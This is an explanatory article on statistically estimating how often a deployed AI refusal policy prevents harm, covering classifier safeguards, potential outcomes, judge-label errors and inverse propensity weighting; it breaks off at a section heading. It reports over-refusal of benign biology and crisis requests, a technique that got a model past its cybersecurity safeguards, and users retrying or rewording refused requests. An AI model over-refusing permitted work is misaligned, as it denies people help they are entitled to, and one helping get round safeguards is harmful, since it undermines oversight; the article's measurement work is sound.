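# Estimating from Logs How Often a Deployed Refusal Policy Prevents Harm: Recorded Probabilities and the Propensity Score

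## Refusals, logs and the outcomes nobody sees

An AI company that offers a language model to the public needs a refusal policy, a rule that determines whether the deployed system answers each request, declines it, or hands it to a weaker model. The policy exists to prevent harm, such as cyberattacks or weapons development, so it is natural to ask how often it does. The company's logs show what happened after the system answered a request, as far as anyone found out, but they cannot show what would have happened if it had answered the requests it refused.

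Statisticians faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In survey sampling, they had to estimate population totals from samples in which some people were more likely to appear than others. In causal inference, medical researchers had to estimate a drug's effect from the records of patients whose doctors had not chosen the drug at random. Later, companies that place advertisements or recommend films wanted to know how many clicks a different ranking would have earned, using only logs of the ranking people saw. All these fields use inverse propensity weighting, which counts some recorded cases more heavily so that they stand in for the missing ones.

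### How a deployed system refuses

Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in June 2026, is a convenient case because the company has described its safeguards in some detail. A classifier, which is a smaller automated system, first scores each request for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two stages for cybersecurity. In the first, a probe that takes little compute checks all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In the second, a separate language model evaluates whatever the probe flags, and both results determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

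The model itself can still refuse a request that gets past the classifier, because it has been trained to decline some things. This happens as the model writes its reply, which can also give partial help. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a holiday show or building explosives. Older training pushed the model towards refusing outright or complying in full, but OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety limits allow in such cases.

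A classifier can also check the model's answer as it is being written. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic of a design in which the classifier first scores the request alone, then scores the whole exchange in batches as the model produces text. If the classifier flags the exchange at any point, the system stops all further output.

What the user then gets depends on how they reach the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the request falls back to a Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user sees a notice. Through the programming interface that developers use, the system by default blocks the request and states the category of refusal, though the developer can add a fallback. So "refused" can mean either that the user got nothing from the system or that they got a real answer from a less capable model, which could also lead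 to harm.

### What the published rates count

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the safeguards triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions, and that it had tuned them so cautiously that they caught some harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and the new update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

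Such rates depend heavily on who is asking what. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that one outside tester saw Fable 5 fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in a general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, saw it refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both results are consistent with the figure of under 5%, since ordinary sessions contain few such questions.

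Cunningham and colleagues report a much lower refusal rate, 0.05% of production traffic (requests from real users), for their final system of classifiers. The figure comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a new system normally runs alongside the live one and records its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so only about one in 110 escalated queries ended as a refusal.

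The size of that improvement depends on the baseline. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported a 0.38% increase in refusals for the first system, on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, and going from 0.38% to 0.05% is a drop of 87%. But Cunningham and colleagues also list 0.073% for the last-generation system in their own comparison, which makes the drop about a third.

More importantly, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas the paper defines it as the share of all production queries that were refused. If the summary's description is correct, all of those refusals were mistakes and could not have prevented harm, but under the paper's definition, an unknown share of them may have stopped real attempts at misuse. The figure is the same in both cases because it measures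 how often the safeguard fires.

A safeguard can fire on a request about something dangerous and still prevent no harm. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, points out that flagging a request adds nothing if the model would have refused it anyway. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separate refusals by a guardrail from refusals by the model behind it. They note that this split applies to the refusals a system emits, not to the harm it prevents.

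In Fable 5's first weeks, Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Each block of the technique raises the trigger rate, but it prevents very little harm if the person can get the same result from another model.

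As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published an estimate of how often its refusals prevent harm. The available data are mostly test results and counts. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful test prompts while answering harmless ones. The index measures behaviour on prompts written for the test, with no user waiting to act on the answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

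OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026), a Chinese news item, quotes the company's commitment to report on the effectiveness of its safeguards, with the first edition covering the second half of 2026. It is not yet known whether "effectiveness" will mean harm prevented or something easier to count.

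The closest thing to a causal estimate comes from *RAW*, in which Kireyev (2026) used public chat logs to estimate how a refusal changes the chance that a user returns to the conversation. For about half of the models that the method could measure precisely, a refusal lowered re-engagement by 3 to 17 percentage points. This is a real effect of refusing on user retention, but the estimate does not measure harm.

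### Two outcomes for every request

To find what a refusal prevented, we compare what happened after the refusal with what would have happened if the system had answered. Researchers in causal inference express this comparison with potential outcomes. Each request has two, Y(1) if the system answers and Y(0) if it refuses. Each outcome equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose someone asks for working code to break into a particular model of home router. If the system answers, this person will use the code to break into a neighbour's router, so Y(1) = 1. If it refuses, the person gives up, so Y(0) = 0 and the refusal prevents a harm. But if the person would respond to a refusal by getting the code elsewhere and using it, then Y(0) = 1 too, and the refusal doesn't prevent the harm.

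The system can only do one of the two things. Write A = 1 if it answered and A = 0 if it refused. The outcome that actually occurs is then

Y = A × Y(1) + (1 − A) × Y(0)

and the other one never happens, so nobody can record it. For a refused request Y(1) is missing, and Y(1) is exactly what one would need to know.

The log therefore consists of rows of the form (X, A, Y). X is the recorded information about the request, such as its topic, language and length. For the router request, a row might read "network security, English, 40 words; refused; no harm". In practice, Y is a harm label, a judgement by a person or a model that harm did or did not follow. Labels can miss harm, partly because it can happen after the log is deleted. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases. If someone prepares an attack with the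 model's help in July and carries it out in October, it is too late to change the label on the July request, unless the company has stored something beyond the ordinary log.

The logging policy is the refusal policy that was running while the log accumulated, and the target policy is the one being evaluated. For Fable 5, the logging policy might be the biology classifier from launch and the target policy the looser one from August. Anyone with the old requests could run the new classifier on them and count how many it would block. Harm under the new classifier can't be counted this way, because the new classifier would answer requests that the old one blocked, and the log has no outcomes for those answers.

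To learn how much harm refusals prevent in total, we can use "answer everything" as the target policy. The harm prevented is the harm that would have occurred under that policy minus the harm that occurred under the logging policy.

### Confounding and overlap

The harm rate among answered requests would be a fair estimate for the refused ones only if the system had refused at random. The safeguard refused requests because they looked dangerous, and if it is any good at detecting danger, a larger share of them would have led to harm. So if 1.5% of answers led to harm, the share of refusals that prevented harm is probably higher than 1.5%.

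Here is an example with invented numbers. A log contains 100,000 requests that look identical in X. Of these, 80,000 come from ordinary accounts, which the system answers with probability 0.9, and harm follows 1% of the answers. The other 20,000 come from accounts with a suspicious history. The system answers these flagged accounts with probability 0.1, and harm follows 20% of the answers. No harm follows a refusal. The safeguard can see the account's history, but the log leaves it out. On average the numbers come out like this:

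| Accounts | Requests | Answered | Harms after an answer | Refused | Harms if the system had answered these too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80,000 | 72,000 | 720 | 8,000 | 80 |
| Flagged | 20,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 18,000 | 3,600 |
| Together | 100,000 | 74,000 | 1,120 | 26,000 | 3,680 |

An analyst who has only the log sees 1,120 harms among 74,000 answers, a rate of 1.5%. Applying that rate to the 26,000 refusals gives an estimate of about 394 harms prevented. The true figure is 3,680, or 14% of the refusals, so the estimate is too low by a factor of more than nine. More data will not help, because with ten times as many requests the analyst would get the same wrong rate and be more confident in it.

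This bias is called confounding. It arises when something outside the analysis affects both whether a request gets an answer and whether harm follows. Here, the account's history lowers the chance of an answer and raises the chance of harm, so the answered requests are much safer than the refused ones. If the log had included the flag, the analyst could have calculated the harm rate for each kind of account separately, 1% and 20%, and arrived at 3,680. Information that the safeguard used but the log omits, such as this flag, is called a hidden input.

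Confounding could also push the estimate up. A safeguard refuses requests based on how they look, and Anthropic says that it deliberately blocks many requests that it knows are probably benign. It also warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous biology look like ordinary research. If the safeguard blocks enough benign requests and attackers disguise theirs well enough, the refused requests could in principle be safer than the answered ones, and the shortcut would then overstate how much harm the refusals prevent.

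Randomly choosing which requests get an answer would remove the confounding, but Kireyev notes that such experiments face ethical and operational constraints in frontier labs' products. One ethical problem is that the experiment could help someone carry out an attack. Without randomized experiments, estimates have to rely on variation already present in the logging policy, so the policy must contain some.

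The condition, called overlap, is that every kind of request must have had some chance of each action that the target policy would take. In the invented log, the system answered flagged accounts one time in ten, which leaves 2,000 answered requests from which to learn about the 18,000 refused ones. If the system had always refused flagged accounts, as a fixed rule would, the log would contain no answers to them, and their 20% harm rate could not be estimated from it.

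The overlap required depends on the target policy. Suppose a company wants to evaluate a policy that answers questions about lab results but still refuses every question about growing viruses. It needs past answers about lab results but not about growing viruses, because the target policy would refuse those questions. Fable 5's launch policy blocked almost all biology queries, so it would leave very few answers of either sort.

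## What "how often a refusal prevents harm" means

In the invented log, refusals prevented 3,680 harms. That is 3.7% of all requests but 14% of refusals, and a company could honestly describe either figure as how often its safeguard prevents harm. The phrase can also refer to the share of requests for which an answer would lead to harm and a refusal would not. Even a perfect experiment usually leaves that share uncertain.

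### Requests, refusals and preventable cases

Harm prevented per request is the harm rate that would result from answering everything, minus the harm rate that actually occurred:

E[Y(1)] − E[Y]

E[ ] stands for an average over all requests. In the invented log, 4.8% of requests would have led to harm if the system had answered them all, and 1.12% did lead to harm, so the refusals prevented 3.68 harms per 100 requests.

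Harm prevented per refusal is an average over refused requests only, which is what the condition after the bar means:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 0]

In the invented log this is 3,680 divided by 26,000, or 14.2%.

To see how these two are related, take a single request and subtract the actual outcome Y from Y(1). The difference is zero if the system answered and Y(1) − Y(0) if it refused. Only refusals contribute, so averaging over all requests gives

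E[Y(1)] − E[Y] = P(A = 0) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 0]

Harm prevented per request is therefore harm prevented per refusal times the refusal rate. In the invented log, 0.142 × 0.26 is 0.037.

When a company changes its policy, one figure can change while the other stays the same. Suppose the company makes the safeguard more cautious, so that the system also refuses 24,000 requests that would have been harmless either way. The policy still prevents the same amount of harm, so harm prevented per request stays at 3.68%. But harm prevented per refusal falls to 7.4%, because the refusals are now less well targeted.

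Both figures are net: if some refusals cause harm, those cases count against the ones that prevent it. The preventable share leaves them out. It is the probability that harm would follow an answer and would not follow a refusal:

P(Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0)

In the causal inference literature, this is the "probability of necessity and sufficiency". *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) defines it as the probability that an outcome would occur with a treatment and would not occur without it. Here the treatment is an answer. No harm follows a refusal in the invented log, so the preventable share is the 4.8% of requests that would lead to harm if answered. These are the 3,680 requests where a refusal prevented harm and the 1,120 where harm followed an answer.

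### What a perfect experiment leaves open

Suppose a company tosses a fair coin for each of many millions of requests and answers only on heads. It records every harm without error and finds that harm follows 5% of answers and 2% of refusals. The coin removes all confounding, so refusing lowers the harm rate by 3 percentage points. But the preventable share could still be anywhere from 3% to 5%. The table shows the two extremes.

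| Per 1,000 requests | Refusing never causes harm | Refusing causes as much harm as the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only if the system answers | 30 | 50 |
| Harm only if the system refuses | 0 | 20 |
| Harm either way | 20 | 0 |
| No harm either way | 950 | 930 |

Each column gives 50 harms per 1,000 if the system answers everyone and 20 if it refuses everyone. The experiment can't distinguish between the columns, because we never observe both outcomes for the same request. More requests would only make the estimates of 5% and 2% more precise.

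The data do set limits. The preventable share lies between

max(0, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]) and min(E[Y(1)], 1 − E[Y(0)])

The upper limit holds because a preventable case requires harm after an answer and no harm after a refusal, so such cases can't be more common than either outcome. The lower limit holds because an answer leads to harm for 5% of requests here, and at most 2% of requests can also lead to harm after a refusal, so at least 3% must be preventable.

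*Probabilities of Causation* (2013), a paper by Tian and Pearl that dates from 2000, derived such limits and proved that they are sharp: no method can narrow them without more data or more assumptions. An ordinary log counts as more data. *Causality in the Can* (2024), a study of Diet Coke and body fat, gives the limits for combined experimental and observational data. For refusals, one of the lower limits that the observational data adds is E[Y(1)] − E[Y], the harm prevented per request.

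Suppose the safeguard normally refuses a quarter of requests, and harm follows only 1% of all requests, compared with 5% if it always answered and 2% if it always refused. The preventable share must be at least 5% − 1% = 4%, so the range narrows to between 4% and 5%. A system can do better than constant refusal only by answering some people whom a refusal would have harmed, so we can infer from the log that such people exist.

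### When refusing causes harm

The width of the range comes entirely from those people. The preventable share is always equal to

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] + P(Y(1) = 0, Y(0) = 1)

where the last term is the share of requests for which refusing causes a harm that answering would have avoided. If refusing never causes harm, the term is zero and the preventable share is exactly the difference that the experiment measures. This assumption is known as monotonicity.

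Monotonicity is easy to believe for requests for code that breaks into routers, but much harder to believe for medical questions. Suppose a parent asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous for a toddler who has just swallowed some, and the safeguard mistakes this for a question about self-harm. The refusal could delay urgent help for the child.

Conversations with people in distress are another likely exception. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) notes that people who mention self-harm to a chatbot are usually expressing distress, not asking for harmful help, and distinguishes refusing dangerous assistance from refusing to engage with the person. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) points out that people with suicidal thoughts may already feel ashamed, so a refusal that scolds them is a particular concern. According to *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), some users experience an abrupt scripted refusal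 as rejection, and the resulting psychological harm may raise the risk of physical harm.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), an audit of real conversations with the mental-health chatbot Ash, quotes a user who had wanted to cut themselves that morning and said the urge went away after the conversation. If Ash had refused to talk, this might have been a case with Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1. One message can't show what the user would otherwise have done, let alone how common such cases are, but it does make it hard to assume that there are none.

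Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, offers a way to narrow the range without assuming monotonicity. The idea is to calculate the limits separately for each kind of request, using the recorded features X (also known as covariates), and then average them. Kallus treats outcome 1 as the good one, so the formulas below swap the roles. Write μ₁(X) for the harm rate after answers to requests with features X, and μ₀(X) for the harm rate after refusals. The preventable share then lies between

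E[max(0, μ₁(X) − μ₀(X))] and E[min(μ₁(X), 1 − μ₀(X))]

Suppose that half of the requests in the coin-toss experiment are about hacking and half come from people in crisis:

| Requests | Harm after an answer | Harm after a refusal | Preventable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 9% | 0% | exactly 9% |
| Crisis | 1% | 4% | 0% to 1% |
| Together | 5% | 2% | 4.5% to 5% |

The totals are still 5% and 2%, but the range is now a quarter as wide. Hacking requests no longer add any uncertainty, because refusing them never leads to harm. Kallus proves that the share can be known exactly only in cases like this one, where for every value of X at least one of the two outcomes is the same for everyone. The range narrows here because the lower limit rises. When harm is rare, the upper limit equals the harm rate after answers, however finely one divides the requests.

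Kallus also applied the method to a French experiment that compared standard benefits for unemployed people with public and private job counselling. The outcome was whether someone had a job within six months. Switching everyone from private to public counselling would have slightly increased the share of people with jobs. Without covariates, the data were consistent with the switch leaving nobody worse off. Although the covariates weren't very informative, including them raised the lower limit on the share of people made worse off above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people must have been worse off.

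Two of Kallus's assumptions are hard to meet with a refusal log. The first is that adjusting for X removes all confounding, which it can't do if there is a hidden input. The second is that one person's outcome doesn't depend on what the system did with someone else's request. But if one user gets an answer and posts it on a forum, refusing the next user may not prevent any harm.

### Harmful text or harm in the world

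So far Y = 1 has meant that harm followed, but we have not said what counts as harm. A company can label a request as harmful when the model produces text that violates a policy or when somebody gets hurt, and these two definitions lead to quite different problems.

If harm means harmful text, most of the difficulties above disappear. A plain refusal contains no harmful text, so Y(0) is zero and refusing can't cause harm under this definition. The company may be able to find the missing outcome by running the model on a refused request, withholding the answer from the user and having a judge read it. But the result measures how much harmful text the safeguard blocked. Estimating how much harm it prevented also requires knowing how often people act on such text and what they do without it.

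The label also depends on how broad the policy is. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese test set in which every label applies to the model's response, so a safe refusal of a dangerous question counts as safe. They count as unsafe a faithful translation of a French sentence that praises smoking and dismisses its dangers, though that translation seems unlikely to injure many people. They also report how often responses were both unsafe and of at least medium practical use to someone who wanted to do harm. For Kimi-K2.5, 28.4% of responses were unsafe and 18.6% were also useful in this way, while for Qwen3.5 the figures were 11.1% and 4.2%. Kimi looks about 2.6 times as harmful as Qwen by the first measure and 4.4 times by the second.

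If harm means harm in the world, the label measures what people care about, but the evidence may arrive very late. In February 2026, an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight victims. *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes a magazine article that presents what it says are the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT but does not disclose its sources. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relays the allegation that the chatbot gave advice on weapon accessories in the months before the attack. If this is true, a label assigned 30 days after the conversation would have missed the harm, and even a correct label wouldn't show whether refusals would have prevented the attack.

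An analyst has to choose and state a time window for counting harm, such as 90 days. If only 40% of harms come to light within the window, and that share is the same whether the system answered or refused, the estimate will include only 40% of the prevented harm.

### Where users go after a refusal

As with the router request, a refusal prevents nothing if the user gets the same help elsewhere and causes the harm anyway. Suppose 100 refused users would have caused harm with an answer, and 60 of them still cause it using another company's model. The refusals prevented 40 harms. But the company can't see what happens on other systems, so its log shows no harm after any of the 100 refusals, and an analyst who assumes that no recorded harm means no harm will report that the refusals prevented 100.

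The error comes from Y(0), so better information about what answering would have led to can't fix it. The true figure also depends on the rest of the market. The same refusal may prevent harm in January and prevent nothing in June, after a less cautious competitor has released a model that can do the task. A company can avoid this dependence by asking only how many harms would have happened with its model's help. That is a legitimate question, but the answer will be larger than the number of harms the refusals prevented.

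When the system hands a request to a weaker model, Y(0) is the outcome of that model's answer, so the comparison is between the two models' answers. Suppose harm follows 5% of answers from the strong model, 4% of answers from the weak one and 1% of outright refusals. Handing the request over prevents one harm per 100 requests, and refusing outright prevents four. An analyst who records both actions as A = 0 gets a mixture of the two effects, and the mixture changes whenever developers change their fallback settings. Giving each action its own potential outcome is better, though the weak model's answers then need harm labels too.

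Users can also try the same system again. Suppose each request from a flagged account has an independent 0.1 chance of being answered. The chance that five tries all fail is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the user gets at least one answer 41% of the time. In the invented log, harm follows 20% of answers to flagged accounts. An analyst who treats each request as a separate case would conclude that the policy cuts the risk of harm from 20% to 2%. For a user who tries up to five times until one request is answered, the policy cuts the risk only to about 8%.

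If a user retries a refused request until one attempt succeeds, the earlier refusals prevented nothing, even though each has its own row in the log with no harm next to it. The unit of analysis should therefore be the user or the episode, meaning everything one user asks in pursuit of the same goal over some period. Y(0) is then the outcome if the system refuses throughout the episode, and the relevant probability is that of at least one answer under the logging policy.

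Social media companies have the same problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest that estimates what share of views go to content that violates a policy. They distinguish this from "user reach", the share of daily users who saw at least one such item, and leave a full treatment of user reach for later because it requires grouping the data by user. Grouping is harder for refusals because a determined user can open a new account and appear in the log as two people who each tried once. The 41% figure also assumes that attempts are independent. If the safeguard gives the same verdict every time, repeating the request achieves nothing. A user who learns from each refusal how to reword the request may do better than 41%.

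### Errors in the harm label

Companies can't have people read every answer, so the harm label usually comes from a language model acting as a judge. When harm is rare, even a judge that seems very accurate can get the harm rate badly wrong.

Suppose 0.1% of answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful answers and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. With 1,089 flags in total, the estimated harm rate is 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate, and only about one flag in twelve is correct.

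Write h for the true harm rate, s for the share of harms that the judge catches, f for its false-positive rate and q for the share of answers that it flags. Then

q = s × h + f × (1 − h)

and solving for h gives the correction

h = (q − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. In the example, the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true rate.

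This correction is exact because the example assumes we know f. In practice, someone has to estimate f by counting how often the judge flags answers that people have found harmless. A person who checks 1,000 such answers should expect about 10 false flags but could easily find 7 or 13. Finding 7 would give a corrected harm rate of 0.44%, more than four times too high, and finding 13 would give −0.24%, which is impossible. Errors in s matter much less. If the judge really caught 80% of harms, the corrected rate would be 0.11%.

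Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − h)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + h² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of answers that the judge labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people checked. When h is 0.001, the error in s is multiplied by one millionth and the error in f by almost one. Even with an unlimited log, getting the standard error down to 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the true harm rate, would require people to check about 1.25 million harmless answers. Lee and colleagues cut off confidence intervals at zero, which removes the impossible values but can't supply the missing precision.

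A small denominator also makes the correction unstable, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). The denominator, s − f, is small when the judge flags harmless answers almost as often as harmful ones. In the example, s − f is large, at 0.89, but the correction is still unstable because q and f are almost equal.

Dobi and colleagues faced this problem at Pinterest, where violations are rare. They calculate that when 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. They therefore tune the judge mainly to avoid false positives, and base the size of their human checks on the number of harmless items needed. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example above, f is 92% of the measured rate.

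False positives do less damage to a comparison. If the judge errs at the same rates in two groups, subtracting one flagged rate from the other cancels the f that false positives add to each. The true difference then only shrinks by the factor s − f, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows. This helps with fallbacks, where the judge reads an answer in both cases. It doesn't help when the system refuses outright, because a judge has almost nothing to flag by mistake in "I can't help with that". The false positives then fall almost entirely on the answers, which makes refusals look more useful than they are.

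The effect of label errors on the estimate depends on which accounts the harm comes from. In the invented log, the harm rate measured with the same judge would be 1.9% for ordinary accounts, nearly double the true rate, and 18.8% for flagged accounts, slightly below the true 20%. The estimate of prevented harm, calculated separately for each kind of account, would be 3,535 instead of 3,680. The error in the total is small because most of the prevented harm is among flagged accounts, where harm is common.

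### How often model judges are wrong

The measurement closest to real use comes from the audit of Ash. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the judge's verdicts, and the clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6. The judge had flagged all 6, along with 5 of the other 594. Nearly half of its flags were wrong, even though its false-positive rate was only 0.84%, close to the 1% in the example. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash, but the blinding gives some protection against bias.

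Even with these good results, the correction is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.3% to 1.9%. If the same judge flags 1.83% of a new batch, as it did here, the corrected rate would be about 1.5% at the low end of that interval and below zero at the high end.

On difficult material the error rates are much higher:

| Source | What the judges read | Share of harms caught | Harmless cases flagged |
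|---|---|---|---|
| Stamatis and colleagues | 600 random conversations with Ash | 100% (6 of 6) | 0.8% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 responses from a safety experiment | 98% | 14% |
| Yang and colleagues, seven judges | 35,508 responses to disguised risky questions | 23% to 64% | 3% to 69% |
| Ren and colleagues, 20 judges | 2,123 conversations with the Replika companion app | – | 3% to 90% |

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compared its judge with human annotators. Humans found 186 of the 500 responses unsafe (37%), and the judge flagged 226 (45%). If the true harm rate were 0.1% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, it would flag almost 14% of responses.

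Yang and colleagues tested judges on questions transformed by methods such as hiding a phrase in the first letters of successive lines. WildGuard, the judge that flagged the fewest safe responses, caught only 23% of the unsafe ones. PolyGuard flagged 69% of safe responses and 43% of unsafe ones, so s − f is negative and a response it flags is less likely to be unsafe than one it doesn't. All the questions were risky, though, and these judges would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) likewise found that judges did only slightly better than chance on 6,442 human-checked cases involving attacks on a model's safeguards.

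The false-flag rates in *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) need similar caution. GPT-5.4 flagged 26% of the harmless conversations and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23%. But the set included only conversations that at least four of six screening models had flagged, so the harmless ones, including a role-play about a kidnapping, were those that most of the screening models had already misclassified.

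False alarms outnumber misses in several other comparisons. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), the judge disagreed with the original human labels on hate speech in 13.6% of cases, mostly by calling harmless text hateful. The judge in *Blind Refusal* (2026) also reported harm more often than two human reviewers did. But in *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, three of the judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, one of them by about twenty to one in one set-up. One judge's safety filter also often refused to label the responses that violated human rights, so the harm rate comes out too low if an analyst drops the unlabelled cases.

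An error rate measured on one kind of request may not apply to another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. A company should therefore estimate s and f on a random sample of its own log, separately for each major kind of request. The human labels in that sample will also contain errors. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers caught about 3 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer, and raised fewer false alarms.

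These judges assess only text, so they can't tell from a conversation whether the user went on to break into a router. If Y means harm in the world, then however accurately they assess the text, they will miss some harms and flag many answers that nobody used.

For harmful text, at least, having people review every flag takes less work than checking 1.25 million harmless answers. In the example, reviewers would read 1,089 answers to find the 90 harmful ones, and careful reviewers would remove nearly all the false positives. The analyst then only has to divide by s to allow for the harms that the judge missed. Estimating s is still laborious, because the 10 missed harms are scattered among the 98,911 answers that the judge passed, about one in every 9,900.

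## Inverse propensity weighting, step by step

Even with perfect harm labels, the log would contain no outcomes for answers the system never gave. Survey statisticians had a similar problem. Suppose a survey of farm output visits one in two large farms and one in fifty small ones. Adding up the output of the visited farms would leave out most of what small farms produce, so each small farm in the sample has to count fifty times and each large one twice.

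*Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (Zhao, 2026) traces the idea to Hansen and Hurwitz in 1943. The general rule, from Horvitz and Thompson's *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952), is to divide each sampled unit's value by its probability of entering the sample, then add up the results. This gives an unbiased estimate of the population total, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeated samples.

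### From farms to refusals

In a refusal log, the answered requests are the sample and all the requests are the population. A request that the system answered with probability 0.1 stands for ten requests, itself and nine similar ones that the system refused. The estimated number of harms if the system had answered everything is therefore

Σ AY/p

where Σ means a sum over every request in the log. Refused requests have A = 0 and add nothing.

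To estimate the harm prevented, we subtract the harms that actually occurred, Σ Y. Some of these followed answers and some followed refusals, so Σ Y = Σ AY + Σ (1 − A)Y, and the estimate becomes

Σ AY(1 − p)/p − Σ (1 − A)Y

The factor (1 − p)/p is the number of refused requests that each answered request stands for. When p = 0.1, it is nine. The last term is the number of harms that followed refusals.

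Now suppose that the example log includes p for every request:

| Accounts | p | Harms after an answer | Weight, 1/p | Harms if all answered | Harms prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 720 | 1.11 | 800 | 80 |
| Flagged | 0.1 | 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| Together | | 1,120 | | 4,800 | 3,680 |

No harm followed a refusal, so nothing more needs to be subtracted. Dividing 3,680 by the 26,000 refusals gives 14.2%, which is the true figure. Applying the raw harm rate of 1.5% gave only 394 prevented harms. The calculation uses A, Y and p, and works even though the log omits the account flag.

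### Why the estimate is right on average

Take one request and hold everything about it fixed, including whether an answer would lead to harm. The only thing left to chance is whether the system answers. Then

E[AY/p] = E[A × Y(1)/p]

= Y(1) × E[A]/p

= Y(1)

The first line assumes that when the system answers, the log records the outcome correctly, and that this outcome doesn't depend on what happened to other requests. The second line moves fixed numbers outside the average. The third replaces E[A] with p, which assumes that the system answered this request with probability p, whatever the outcome of an answer would have been. This step also requires p to be above zero (the overlap condition). Summing over all requests gives the total number of harms under "answer everything", because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

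Confounding can't bias the estimate if these assumptions hold. The system can give dangerous requests a much lower chance of an answer, as long as it logs that chance.

### Other target policies

A company will rarely want to answer everything, but it may want to evaluate a somewhat looser safeguard. Write π(a|x) for the probability that the target policy would take action a on request x. Each logged outcome then gets the weight

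w = π(a|x) / (probability with which the system took the logged action)

The denominator is p for an answer and 1 − p for a refusal. If the system can also hand requests to a weaker model, that action needs its own probability. The estimated harm under the target policy is Σ wY. In their lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, Agarwal and Kakade (2019) prove that this general form is also unbiased if there is overlap.

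For "answer everything", π is 1 for answers and 0 for refusals, so the weight of each answer is again 1/p. Now suppose the company is considering a policy that always answers ordinary accounts and answers flagged accounts half the time. The 720 harms from ordinary accounts keep their weight of 1.11, and the 400 from flagged accounts each get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The estimate is 800 + 2,000 = 2,800 harms, compared with 1,120 under the current policy.

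### How much one log can be off

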